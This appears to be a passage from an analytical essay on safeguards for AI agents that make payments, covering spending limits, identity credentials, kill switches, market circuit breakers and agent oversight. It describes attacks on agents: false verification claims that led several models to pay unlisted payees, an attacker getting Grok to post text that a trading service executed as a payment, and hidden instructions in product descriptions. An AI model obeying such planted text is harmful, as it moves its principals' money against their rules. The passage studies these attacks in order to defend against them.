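The company with 1,000 agents makes 3.6 million payments an hour, so a 5% rate would stop 180,000 good payments every hour. If each went to a person for a 30-second review, the company would need 1,500 reviewers working at any moment.

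The planned test also cannot show whether a principal's rules are too strict, because every legitimate request in the test complies with them. In real use, a wrongly blocked payment is more likely to be one the principal wanted but did not foresee, such as a purchase from a new supplier.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay in a small simulation of instant bank transfers in India. A request for data took an average of 8.0 milliseconds when the data were free, 107.4 when the agent had to pay, and 86.9 when the server also enforced spending limits. Most of the delay therefore comes from the payment process. The average was probably lower with limits because the server refused half of those requests, and a refusal skips the steps of a real payment. The test therefore cannot isolate how much delay the limits add.

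The agent made 20 ordinary requests of $10 each against a daily budget of $100, so ten were refused. Because the researchers chose these numbers, the 50% refusal rate doesn't predict the rate in other systems. But the result shows that a budget can't distinguish a busy day from a faulty agent. A firm can roughly estimate its own rate by applying proposed limits to last month's payments and counting how many good ones they would have refused.

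*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of what such a check can prevent. Uchibeke works for the company that designed the check. In a public contest that began in March 2026, people competed for prizes by trying to make a simulated bank's AI agent break its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 language models, with and without a fixed check between the model and the payment function.

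In the three setups with a list of permitted payees, the models without the check paid someone who was not on the list in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of the 69,297 runs, although 25,370 included a successful payment. The check refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers that the models requested, 148 of them because of the payee.

Uchibeke's count of zero mainly confirms that the software worked as designed. It covers payments to payees who were not on the list, and the check exists to refuse those payments.

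Of the 140 forbidden payments made without the check, 112 followed attempts that included a false claim that the payee had already passed verification. Seven of the 14 models made at least one such payment. That trick does not work on a fixed check because the check only compares the payee with the list and does not read the conversation.

Doing without the check would be risky even for a firm that chose one of the five models that made no forbidden payments. No single attempt in these setups succeeded against more than five models, which suggests that models have different weak points and that one that resisted these attempts may fail against a new one.

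According to Uchibeke, the check had a median delay of 53 milliseconds in an earlier measurement. This adds less than 3% to a two-second stablecoin payment. The delay matters more if many agents share one budget, because the software has to update the total for one payment at a time. If each update took 53 milliseconds, the software could handle only about 19 payments a second, far fewer than the 1,000 that the example company makes. Much of the 53 milliseconds is probably spent on other work that can happen in parallel, but the update itself would have to take less than a millisecond. If it took longer, the company could divide its budget among groups of agents, each with its own counter, and accept that some groups will run out while others have money left.

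Neither Uchibeke nor Uddin and colleagues measured how often such checks block legitimate payments in real business. All of Uchibeke's requests came from the contest, and Uddin and colleagues used invented ones.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A digital signature proves only that someone with a particular private key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since.

A signature does not show that a payment is new, because it remains valid if an attacker copies the signed message and sends it again. Uddin and colleagues tested this with signed tokens that each entitled the holder to one download. The server blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token, but only because it kept a record of the tokens it had already accepted. The one-time number in an x402 payment is also meant to prevent reuse.

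A signature also doesn't show that the payment makes sense. Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer was technically valid. In one of Uchibeke's setups, the agent could pay only one approved payee, and was supposed to do so only for documented transfers. Of the 1,293 attempts in this setup, 809 led all 14 models to make a payment, always to the approved payee. Some of these payments may have been proper, but the approved-payee list could not show whether the person who asked was entitled to the payment or had given a true reason for it.

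With an AP2 mandate, the user's signature shows which conditions the user accepted in advance. The agent's signature shows that the agent chose a particular purchase, but an attacker may have influenced that choice. Whether the user legally consented to the purchase is a separate question.

The most expensive mistake is treating a genuine message as an order. On 4 May 2026, a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost about $175,000. According to Belkin's *The risks related to AI Agent Wallets*, this happened without anyone stealing a key or exploiting a fault in a blockchain program. An attacker got Grok to publish a particular text, and Bankr, an automated trading service, treated the post as a payment order and carried it out.

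The post did come from Grok's account, but that did not prove that anyone entitled to spend the money wanted a payment. Anyone talking to a chatbot can partly control its public replies, so a service that accepts those replies as orders in effect lets strangers give orders. The service that moves the money therefore has to require a separate authorization. Asking the chatbot to word its replies more carefully would not solve the problem.

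According to Belkin, an attacker had already taken about $330,000 from the same wallet by the same route in March 2025, and the developers had then blocked that route. They left the block out when they rewrote the system, because nobody had recorded it as a permanent requirement. An automated test that repeated the old attack after every change would probably have revealed that the block was missing.

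Belkin runs a marketing agency and is not a security researcher, but his main recommendation matches the three-layer model. He would put spending limits in the wallet or the system that holds the money, because an attacker can get a language model to ignore an instruction such as "never spend more than $100". With a $100 daily limit in the wallet, the attacker could have taken at most $100 that day, provided the same trick could not also raise the limit. Belkin therefore wants any increase in an agent's permissions to be confirmed through a separate channel. In AESP, the principal must confirm a higher budget with a fingerprint or face scan.

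### Knowing whose agent it is

Know Your Agent refers to proposed checks that tie a software agent to an identified person or firm and to the authority the agent received. They are modeled on Know Your Customer, the checks banks make before opening an account.

Visa and Mastercard are building such checks into their card networks. They register agents and give them signatures and tokens so that a shop can tell an approved agent from a malicious bot. Griffin, McKenna and colleagues report in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) that both networks have processed live payments by agents since December 2025.

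Griffin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for agents that work for companies. They wrote their paper for GLEIF, the foundation that manages the Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies companies in financial transactions. An agent would carry an "Agent Mandate Credential", a signed digital document that shows which company the agent works for and what the company allows it to do. A seller could verify this without having dealt with the company before. GLEIF would benefit if the credential were widely adopted, since it would build on GLEIF's identifier.

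Open registries offer less assurance because anyone can add an agent to some of them. A registry helps only if someone checks who is behind each entry.

Identity checks help a victim find the responsible firm and make it harder for a dishonest seller to return under a new name. They do much less to prevent mistakes. The Grok account was one of the best-known AI accounts, and the money still left the wallet. An identified agent can still make a bad purchase or pass on an attacker's instructions.

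A credential must also stop working when the firm withdraws the agent's authority. The firm can issue credentials that expire quickly, and AP2's designers recommend the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. Alternatively, the seller can check with the issuer before each sale that the credential is still valid.

With short-lived credentials, the loss from a hijacked agent depends on how long each credential lasts. Suppose an attacker takes over an agent that spends ten cents a second, just after it receives a new credential. The attacker can spend $360 if the credential lasts an hour and $30 if it lasts five minutes. But with five-minute credentials, a company with 1,000 agents must issue 12,000 credentials an hour.

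If the seller checks with the issuer for each purchase, the company can withdraw an agent's authority almost at once, but each purchase takes slightly longer and depends on another service. If that service fails, sellers must either refuse every agent or accept some whose authority has ended. Sellers could save time by storing the issuer's answers for ten minutes, but a withdrawn credential might then keep working for up to ten minutes.

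Griffin and colleagues expect the problem to grow because agents will often work in groups, for short periods and on small parts of a task. Firms may have to issue, change and revoke credentials while the work is under way. Getting an outside organization to approve every new sub-agent could take longer than the task itself. But if an agent can issue credentials to its own sub-agents, each credential must be traceable to the firm through a chain of credentials, and a seller must check every link in that chain because any of them may have been revoked.

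Revocation also stops only payments the agent has not yet signed. If the agent signed a payment a second before the firm revoked its credential, the seller may already have the signed payment and can still submit it for settlement.

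## Stopping transactions already under way

An agent's owner may be able to stop a payment for a moment after the agent signs it. With an x402 payment in USDC, the payer can send the token's program a cancellation that names the payment's one-time number. The cancellation must reach the blockchain before the payment does, which may leave only a second or two. The owner could also empty the wallet so that every outstanding payment fails for lack of money, but that transfer also takes about two seconds.

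In a run of thousands of payments, most of the money a firm can still save is in payments the agents have not signed yet. There are four main ways to protect it.

| Means | What triggers it | Who usually controls it | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Payments exceed a set number or amount in a set time | The principal, the wallet or the payment provider | Only the payments above the limit |
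| Circuit breaker | A price, volume or loss crosses a set threshold | The operator of a market or payment system | Everyone's activity there, usually for a fixed time |
| Kill switch | A person or a monitoring program decides to stop | The principal, the payment provider or the operator | One agent, one firm's agents or a whole service, until someone restarts it |
| Freeze | A bank, token issuer or authority decides, often after a report of theft | The bank, the issuer or the payment network | The money in an account, or a customer's access to a network |

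A rate limit reduces the loss per second, while a circuit breaker or kill switch shortens the time over which losses occur. A freeze can increase the amount recovered because it may hold money that has already been sent.

Suppose a fault makes the company's 1,000 agents pay ten times as often as usual and waste $1,000 a second. Over 15 minutes they would lose $900,000. A rate limit of $200 a second would cut that to $180,000. If the company had its own circuit breaker, set to stop payments when the agents spend more than $2,000 in any ten seconds, it would trip about one second after the fault began, after a loss of roughly $1,100. Neither control would react if the agents paid the wrong sellers at the normal rate.

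### How securities markets stop trading

In the United States, exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The exchanges introduced the first version of these halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987.

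A system called "limit up-limit down" prevents anyone from trading an individual stock outside a price band, which is set around the stock's average price over the past five minutes. For most stocks priced above $3, the band extends 5% either side of that average for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

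Brokers must also control what their customers send to the exchange. The SEC adopted rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) to limit the losses brokers could suffer by giving customers direct access to markets. The codified rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates.

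The threshold on total exposure stops a run of orders. Once a customer reaches it, the broker's system rejects every further order that would add to the exposure, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The rule lets the broker set the amount but requires it to keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight Capital had a $2 million account limit that did not block any orders, which shows why the rule requires a limit that can.

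The European Union has more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the EU's securities regulator, confirms that this covers every trading venue the firm uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Without this information, it would have to stop all its algorithms to stop one faulty one.

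The regulation also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repeats, the trading system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must alert staff within five seconds of an unexpected event. At Knight's pace of about 1,500 executions a second, a five-second delay would allow about 7,500 executions before the first alert, so an automatic throttle could prevent much more of the damage than an alert could.

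Firms must test these controls every year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must also be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, which is harder than cancelling its orders. A firm that has bought shares and sold futures as a hedge, for example, still has both positions after its program stops.

The European rules require controls at the broker and the exchange as well as at the trading firm. A broker that gives clients electronic access must apply separate controls to their orders and be able to stop the orders or withdraw access. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also gives the exchange a kill function, which it can use to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member's own systems have failed, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension.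 If the exchange's own trading system malfunctions, it can also cancel completed trades.

A trading firm's kill function cancels only unexecuted orders. An order to buy shares can wait on an exchange for hours, but an agent's payment is usually pending for only seconds. A similar switch for payments would therefore have little to cancel and would be useful mainly for preventing later payments.

### Do halts calm a market?

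China's circuit breaker is the best-known failure. Regulators introduced it to prevent another crash after the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%. On 7 January its loss reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. According to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016), the market was open for only 14 minutes that day, excluding the pause.

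The regulator suspended the rule that evening. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports that by then shares had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. Analysts and investors said the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

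Many critics blamed the "magnet effect", an idea that Jian and colleagues trace to a 1994 paper by Subrahmanyam. In that paper's model, a trader who has to sell would normally spread the sales over time. If a halt looks likely, the trader sells early to avoid being unable to sell during it. When enough traders do this, their sales push the price to the threshold and cause the halt.

Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. As the index approached the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but neither ordinary volatility nor the chance that the price would fall further changed much. Jumps did not become more likely in a comparison period without a breaker, although that period included a fall large enough to have triggered one. They also found that more traders wanted to trade at once, while the supply of orders for them to trade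 against did not grow.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, likewise conclude that the halts failed to steady the market. In their view, the halts made prices slower to absorb new information and increased volatility and speculation.

Other evidence on the magnet effect is mixed. Not every study of China's breaker finds one. Jian and colleagues also list earlier studies from other markets, of which four found an effect and three did not. Most of the earlier research concerns price limits on single shares, because market-wide halts are rare. China's breaker operated for four days and tripped on two of them, which is too little experience to show how halts work in general.

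The US halts are some evidence that the distance between thresholds matters. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a halt on four days, but it did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of them. That doesn't prove the pauses helped, but US traders returning after a 7% fall had another six percentage points before the next halt, while traders in China had two. The five-second pause during the flash crash of 2010 also came just before futures prices recovered.

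Price bands had a harder test on 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. The SEC's staff examined that morning in a research note, *Equity Market Volatility*. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares. Those 1,058 halts involved only 327 products, an average of more than three each, so one five-minute pause was evidently not enough for many of them.

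A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, a safeguard kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders could not tell what those funds were worth, and fund prices fell rapidly.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also had extreme price swings, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. Also, 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. The bands may well have prevented trades at absurd prices, but we cannot tell how many from a count of halts.

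### Why agents are harder to stop

An exchange can halt trading because every order for its market passes through its computers. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that such halts depend on regulated firms, central control and clear responsibility. Agents that work across several platforms may operate without any of these.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, adds that many people and organizations may control the agents in a market, so perhaps nobody can see the market's overall state.

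Suppose a company's agents normally spend $100 a second, divided equally among five payment providers, and each provider pauses any customer that spends more than $50 a second through it. If a fault doubles the spending, each provider handles only $40 a second, and none pauses the company. A control that measures the company's total spending could have a threshold of $150 a second and would react at once. The company can build that control for its own agents, but nobody can easily build one for the agents of many companies.

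Agents can also switch to another payment method. An x402 seller can list several, so an agent whose payment fails may try the next one. Switching is useful when the payment provider is at fault, but it defeats the halt when the agent is at fault. This is a reason to put the agent's kill switch in its wallet or at the bank that holds its money.

Switching can spread congestion too. Suppose five providers can each process 1,000 payments a second and each receives 700. If one stops and the agents divide its payments evenly among the others, each of the remaining four receives 875. If a second one stops, the last three each receive about 1,167, which is more than they can process. Queues build up at those providers, and their circuit breakers may trip.

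The magnet effect could be stronger with agents because they can react to a threshold within seconds. If a bank pauses withdrawals when 10% of its deposits have left within an hour, any agent that can see that 8% has gone has a good reason to withdraw immediately. The bank could keep the threshold secret, but agents might infer it from earlier pauses. Paying everyone the same reduced share after a loss, as in the AgentBank design, would do more to remove the reason to hurry.

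### When a halt leaves a job half done

Suppose the research firm's agent is producing a forecast of port congestion. It needs a $30 dataset, two hours on a rented computer for $50 and a $20 license for forecasting software. After the agent pays for the dataset and the computer, a circuit breaker stops all payments for three hours. The computer sits idle until the rental ends because the agent can't buy the license, and the firm has spent $80 without getting a forecast.

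With all-or-nothing settlement, either all three payments go through or none does. A program on a blockchain can make the three transfers in a single transaction, and if any transfer fails, the blockchain discards the whole transaction. A halt before settlement would leave the firm with its $100, and after settlement there would be no payments left to stop.

Three ordinary x402 payments would not achieve this, because each seller's facilitator could submit its own signed payment without the others. The firm would have to sign one instruction that covers all three. The sellers would also have to accept payment on the same blockchain and be ready at the same time. Even then, the arrangement would guarantee only the payments, so a seller could still deliver a useless file.

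If one seller wants a bank transfer and another wants a stablecoin, the firm's software can first ask each payment provider to reserve the money. When all confirm, the software tells them to pay. If any refuses, the others release the money. A halt can still come after one provider has paid but before the next has. To avoid that, providers could refuse new groups of payments during a halt but let a group finish once its first payment has gone through, which would make stopping take a few seconds longer.

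Compensating payments suit jobs that take hours, since reserving money for that long would be expensive. The sellers agree in advance what they will refund if the buyer cannot complete the job. The computer company might return $45 of the $50 if the firm hasn't used the machine, while the data seller returns nothing because the firm already has a copy of the file. The firm has then spent $35 and keeps the dataset, which it may be able to use later.

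A halt on all payments would also block refunds. The system could exempt refunds, but it would need to check that each one goes to the original payer and does not exceed the original amount. Otherwise, a thief could get any payment past the halt by labeling it a refund.

### Automated overseers with people above them

Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight for markets in which agents trade. Automated overseers would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger. Other automated systems would examine the flagged cases and could place temporary holds on transactions or accounts while gathering information. Human experts would decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

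Whether people could keep up depends mainly on how many cases the second level resolves. If the overseers flag 0.1% of the example company's 3.6 million payments an hour, 3,600 cases go to the second level. If it resolves 99% of them, 36 remain. These would be the hard cases, and at ten minutes each they would keep six people busy. If it resolves only 90%, 360 remain and the company needs 60 people. Tomašev and colleagues report no test that would show which figure is more realistic.

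The overseers could also fail alongside the agents they watch, particularly if both use the same language model. An instruction hidden in a seller's product description might mislead both the buyer's agent and the overseer that reads it. Overseers would be less likely to repeat an agent's errors if they used fixed rules where possible and a different model for the rest. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that overseers would not be enough by themselves and want a wider framework of laws and institutions.

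An overseer can be right to flag a payment and still be too late to stop it. If it takes five seconds to flag a stablecoin payment that settles in two, the money is already in the seller's wallet. A temporary hold helps only if the overseer has power over that wallet or the system delays settlement until the check is complete.

The paper also suggests a separate currency for trade between agents. People could supervise the points where it converts into ordinary money. During a crisis, an operator could close those points to protect the wider economy while agents continued to trade among themselves. However, sellers would have less use for money they could not convert, and agents might rush to convert it if they expected a closure.

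### Cutting off access and freezing money

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton proposes controlling agents through their access to payments. He works in payments operations at the Bank of England, but the article appeared on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, and does not represent its official position. An agent can run on many computers in several countries, with no single off switch. Denton argues that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa or Swift could in practice serve as a kill switch for an agent that depends on them.

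Payments are also easier to control than many other things an agent does. Banks can measure and limit their amounts, and most pass through a few companies that already screen customers and block payments under money-laundering and sanctions laws. Denton suggests registering wallets that agents control, limiting what those wallets can spend, and establishing in advance the power to cut off agents in high-risk situations. Authorities could later relax these controls if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

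Denton argues that agents using cryptocurrency would still usually depend on the regulated financial system, because most meaningful economic activity involves it and an agent has to go through an exchange or a similar service to turn its tokens into ordinary money. This argument is weaker for agents that sell data for stablecoins and spend the same stablecoins on computing, because they may not need to convert anything. But Denton also expects large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become points of control, and x402 traffic already depends heavily on one facilitator and one stablecoin, USDC.

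Circle can freeze USDC, the stablecoin it issues. The program that moves the tokens contains a list of blocked addresses, and once Circle adds an address, the tokens there can't move. In August 2022 Circle froze about $75,000 connected to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, after the US government imposed sanctions on the service. In November 2023 Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, froze $225 million that it linked to a human-trafficking and fraud group in Southeast Asia. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires licensed issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order.

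Freezing tokens is a weak remedy for mistaken payments by agents. The payer must notice the mistake and convince the issuer to act, while the recipient can take just seconds to exchange the tokens for a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze. An issuer is also unlikely to investigate a dispute over five cents. A freeze alone doesn't return the money. Tether can destroy frozen tokens and issue new ones to a victim, but that normally requires some proof of who the victim is.

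A freeze can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If a payment company keeps the money of 1,000 customers at one blockchain address, the issuer cannot freeze one customer's share without freezing the rest. USDC's program also lets Circle pause all USDC transfers on a blockchain. This could stop a runaway group of agents, but it would also stop everyone else from transferring USDC on that blockchain.

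Cutting off a single customer has a similar problem. The company with 1,000 agents might be unable to pay its staff because one agent had a fault. Separate wallets for agents would limit the harm, which is one advantage of the registration that Denton suggests. He leaves open who should have the power to cut agents off, but mentions central banks, consumer regulators and a possible new authority.

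Some mistakes are too small and ordinary for these measures to catch. Denton describes a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. No payment network would have flagged the purchase as unusual, but a $20 limit in the wallet would have prevented it.

### Switches in several places

Davidovic and Tourpe accept the need for kill switches but warn that a badly designed one can become a single point of failure or a target for attackers. An attacker who gains control of it can shut down a service without stealing anything.

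An attacker may be able to halt payments without controlling the switch. If a facilitator's circuit breaker trips at 5,000 payments a second, anyone who can make payments at that rate can trip it. Doing so may cost very little, as the self-payments of November 2025 showed. A limit on each payer would help, although an attacker can open many wallets to get around it.

Davidovic and Tourpe therefore recommend placing switches at several levels of the payment system, under different organizations, with clear rules about who can use them and a record of each use. They also prefer gradual restrictions over sudden shutdowns. The example company might first halve its agents' spending rate, then allow payments only to sellers it has used before, and stop the agents completely only if the problem continues.

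The company can save a great deal by stopping only the faulty agents. If 50 of the 1,000 received a bad software update, stopping those 50 ends the loss of $5 a second while the other 950 continue to make $95 of useful purchases a second. To do this, the company must know which agents received the update, much as European trading firms must know which algorithm sent each order.

However, distributed control can fail to stop every payment if even one provider responds too late. Suppose a fault affects payments through five providers, and each has a 90% chance of stopping its share in time. If their responses are independent, the chance that all five succeed is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A central switch would be faster if it worked. One compromise is to let any provider stop a single agent on its own authority but require two organizations to agree before anyone can stop a whole service.

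Central banks have not settled whether markets with AI agents need safeguards, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. Breeden raised the question in her June speech and expects simulations to help answer it.

Such tests should also cover what happens when the agents restart. After a 15-minute halt, the 1,000 agents have missed 900,000 payments, and working at twice their normal rate, they would need another 15 minutes to catch up. They would then be spending $200 a second, the limit of the company's own circuit breaker, so one slightly larger purchase could stop them again. The company could raise the limit for a while, but then a fault that the repair had missed could also cause more spending without tripping the breaker. It would be safer to restart a few agents at a time and cancel any purchases that nobody needs anymore.

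## Whether controls must be there from the start

A firm can put a spending limit in its agents' wallets whenever it likes. Other controls, such as a hold before payments become final or a halt across several payment companies, need many parties to act together. Some researchers argue that those parties should act early. The argument has four premises:

1. People cannot check each transaction.
2. Many losses are impossible to reverse.
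3. No single party sees how all the agents behave together.
4. Controls become much harder to add once many people use a protocol.

Developers and operators must therefore build controls into protocols and settlement systems before use grows.

The evidence for the first three premises is fairly good, though people can still watch totals, card payments are reversible, and one facilitator sees most x402 payments on Base. Even without these exceptions, the three premises would show only that agents need automatic controls at some point, and the case for having them from the start depends entirely on the fourth premise.

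In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that circuit breakers across platforms and monitoring of whole agent populations are cheaper to build now and could become "expensive or impossible to retrofit once agent populations operate at scale". They cite no evidence for this in their conclusion.

### Why late controls may be hard to add

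One obstacle to adding controls later is compatibility with older software. Suppose developers add a field to x402 that proves an agent is within its budget. Older software neither sends nor reads the field. If 30% of buyers and 30% of sellers have updated, and they trade at random, only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of payments get the new check. To cover half of all payments, about 71% of each side must update. A seller could refuse payments without the field, but if only 30% of buyers had updated, it would turn away the other 70%. IPv6, the internet's newer address system, has had the same problem, because computers that use only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with those that use only the older system. Three decades after its first specification, only about half of Google's users connect through IPv6.

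Users may also prefer the system with fewer restrictions. Sellers, for example, would have good reason to favor a service that pays them without a hold. Some developers see the lack of restrictions as the system's main purpose. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy: A Blockchain-Based Foundation for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that agents issue their own identities, hold their own money, trade without anyone's approval and pay for their own computing from what they earn. Such an agent would have no principal with a reason to install a spending limit.

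Companies may leave a shared protocol to gain more control over their customers. *Governance by Design* (2026) lists x402 among several competing protocols and warns that agents and their operators may give up shared standards for proprietary ones that offer a short-term advantage. It calls for a standards body to settle conflicts and manage version changes.

Once a developer publishes a program on Ethereum, nobody can change its code unless the developer included a way to replace it. If a program that can't be changed lacks a limit, users have to move their money to a new program themselves. Xu wants such a program to serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court, which would leave nobody to appeal to if the code were wrong.

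There may be no one with the authority to impose controls later. Reid and colleagues observe that the parts of a shared halt are well understood, but no standards body has brought the operators together to assemble them. It is also unclear what law would protect an operator that stopped everyone's transactions. An identity rule introduced later would also have to deal with the agents that already exist. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

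### Controls that came late

US exchanges had no market-wide trading halts on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force recommended them the following January, and the exchanges had them in place by October 1988. After the flash crash of May 2010, the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual large companies' shares in about five weeks. Share trading was already enormous both times, so heavy use of a system does not by itself prevent controls from being added later.

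Adding controls to the stock market later was easier because trading went through a small number of exchanges, which could change their own computers without asking investors to update anything. Regulators had the power to approve the new rules, and traders who disliked them had no comparable market to move to. Agent payments share some of these conditions, since the facilitator that handles most x402 payments on Base could start pausing them tomorrow. But it could not make other facilitators do the same, and a seller can switch to one of them far more easily than a stockbroker can leave the stock market.

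Bank of America mailed out its first credit cards in 1958, but Congress didn't pass the Fair Credit Billing Act until 1974. The act gives customers 60 days to dispute a wrong charge and lets them withhold the disputed amount while the bank investigates. Nobody had to replace the cards or the shops' equipment, because the act changed only what banks owed their customers. Congress had authority over every bank that issued cards, and each bank could pass a disputed charge back to the shop through the card network. Customers also still had the money, since the bill came after the purchase.

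A shopper whose agent pays by credit card benefits from the same law. With stablecoins, the buyer has already paid in full and may know the seller only as a wallet address. Facilitators are identifiable companies, so a legislature could still require them to refund mistaken payments. For purchases of a few cents, they would have to issue the refunds automatically.

Reid and colleagues themselves mention a control that spread late and without any authority behind it. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic, opened to the public in December 2015, when the web was more than 20 years old. By early 2020, the encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox had risen from about 40% to about 80%. Browser makers helped by labeling unencrypted sites as insecure. Reid and colleagues would like something similar for agents' identities, but they say no one yet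 has the standing or funding to run it. The example weakens their claim that retrofitting may be impossible. But encryption protects a website even if no other site uses it, whereas a shared halt does little until most payment companies join.

These late controls also did nothing about earlier losses. The halts of 1988 did not help anyone who had sold shares in the crash.

### The DAO, June 2016

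The DAO, the fund whose investors recovered their money on Ethereum in 2016, was a program on the blockchain that held about 14% of all ether, the network's currency. Investors could leave by splitting their share off into a new fund. The program sent out the money before it reduced the investor's balance, so an investor's program could request another withdrawal during the transfer and be paid again. Programmers had publicly described this type of flaw about a week before the theft, but the fund had no quick way to change its code. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used the flaw to move about 3.6 million ether into a new fund.

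The same code then delayed the attacker through rules meant to give investors time, not to stop thieves. A new fund had to stay open for 27 days so that other people could join, and any withdrawal after that required a proposal with its own waiting period.

The developers needed the time to replace their first plan, which was for the network's operators to ignore transactions from the funds involved. They dropped it on 28 June, after researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. On 20 July, most operators switched to the software that undid the theft.

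Opponents said this broke Ethereum's central promise that nobody can override a program. In an informal vote beforehand, weighted by ether held, about 87% supported the change, but the voters held only about a twentieth of all ether. The opponents continued running the old version as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the coins.

A later case suggests that time alone would not have been enough. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a program that hundreds of wallets depended on, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth more than $150 million. This time there was no deadline, because no one could move the money. But a proposal to restore it lost a vote in April 2018, and the ether is still frozen. The DAO's investors had an advantage in 2016 because so many of Ethereum's users had money in the fund.

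A company whose agents make mistaken x402 payments would have neither the time nor the support to reverse them by splitting the network. A split would also cause a problem that hardly existed in 2016. Each version of the network would have its own copy of every USDC balance, but Circle holds only enough dollars to honor one set, so it would probably decide which version survived.

Circle can change its own token much more easily. In x402 payments, the payer signs a payment and someone else submits it, which USDC's code could not process when Circle launched the token in 2018. Circle added that function in August 2020 by replacing the code, and token holders did not have to do anything. It could presumably add a delay or a spending limit in the same way, because it had included a way to replace the code from the start, though some users would then switch to another stablecoin.

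### Designed and spontaneous agent economies

Tomašev and colleagues apply the question of timing to whole economies. They distinguish agent economies that somebody designs from those that arise spontaneously as people adopt the technology. They also distinguish "impermeable" (sealed) economies from "permeable" (open) ones, according to how easily the agent economy and the ordinary economy affect each other. The table gives an example of each combination.

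| | Sealed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market where agents trade with play money | A supervised trial in which agents manage a university's electricity |
| Spontaneous | A market that stays separate because agents and people find it hard to trade with each other | Agents that buy data and computing with USDC |

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a completely sealed economy would be useless because agents could not buy anything for people. They expect a spontaneous and open economy unless someone intervenes. Current agent payments fit that description fairly well. The market that uses Coinbase's x402 arose without a designer, and it is open because exchanges convert USDC into dollars.

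An economy's openness depends on the combined choices of everyone involved. If one exchange refuses to convert agents' money, another can accept it. Closing the economy off would therefore take an agreement among many companies and probably several countries. The number of parties that must agree grows with use. This supports the fourth premise for controls at the boundary, even if the software is easy to change.

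Tomašev and colleagues want guardrails in place in advance, but they also recommend supervised trials and gradual rollouts. These aims partly conflict, because the spontaneous economy can keep growing while the trials run.

### Experiments with agent societies

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested how rules affect a small society of agents. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents built on models from either the GPT or the DeepSeek family. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day, plus a little for every call to its model. An agent that ran out could no longer take part. Each world lasted 25 days and offered three cybersecurity tasks a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, vote and give one another energy, but had no instructions on how to trade or cooperate.

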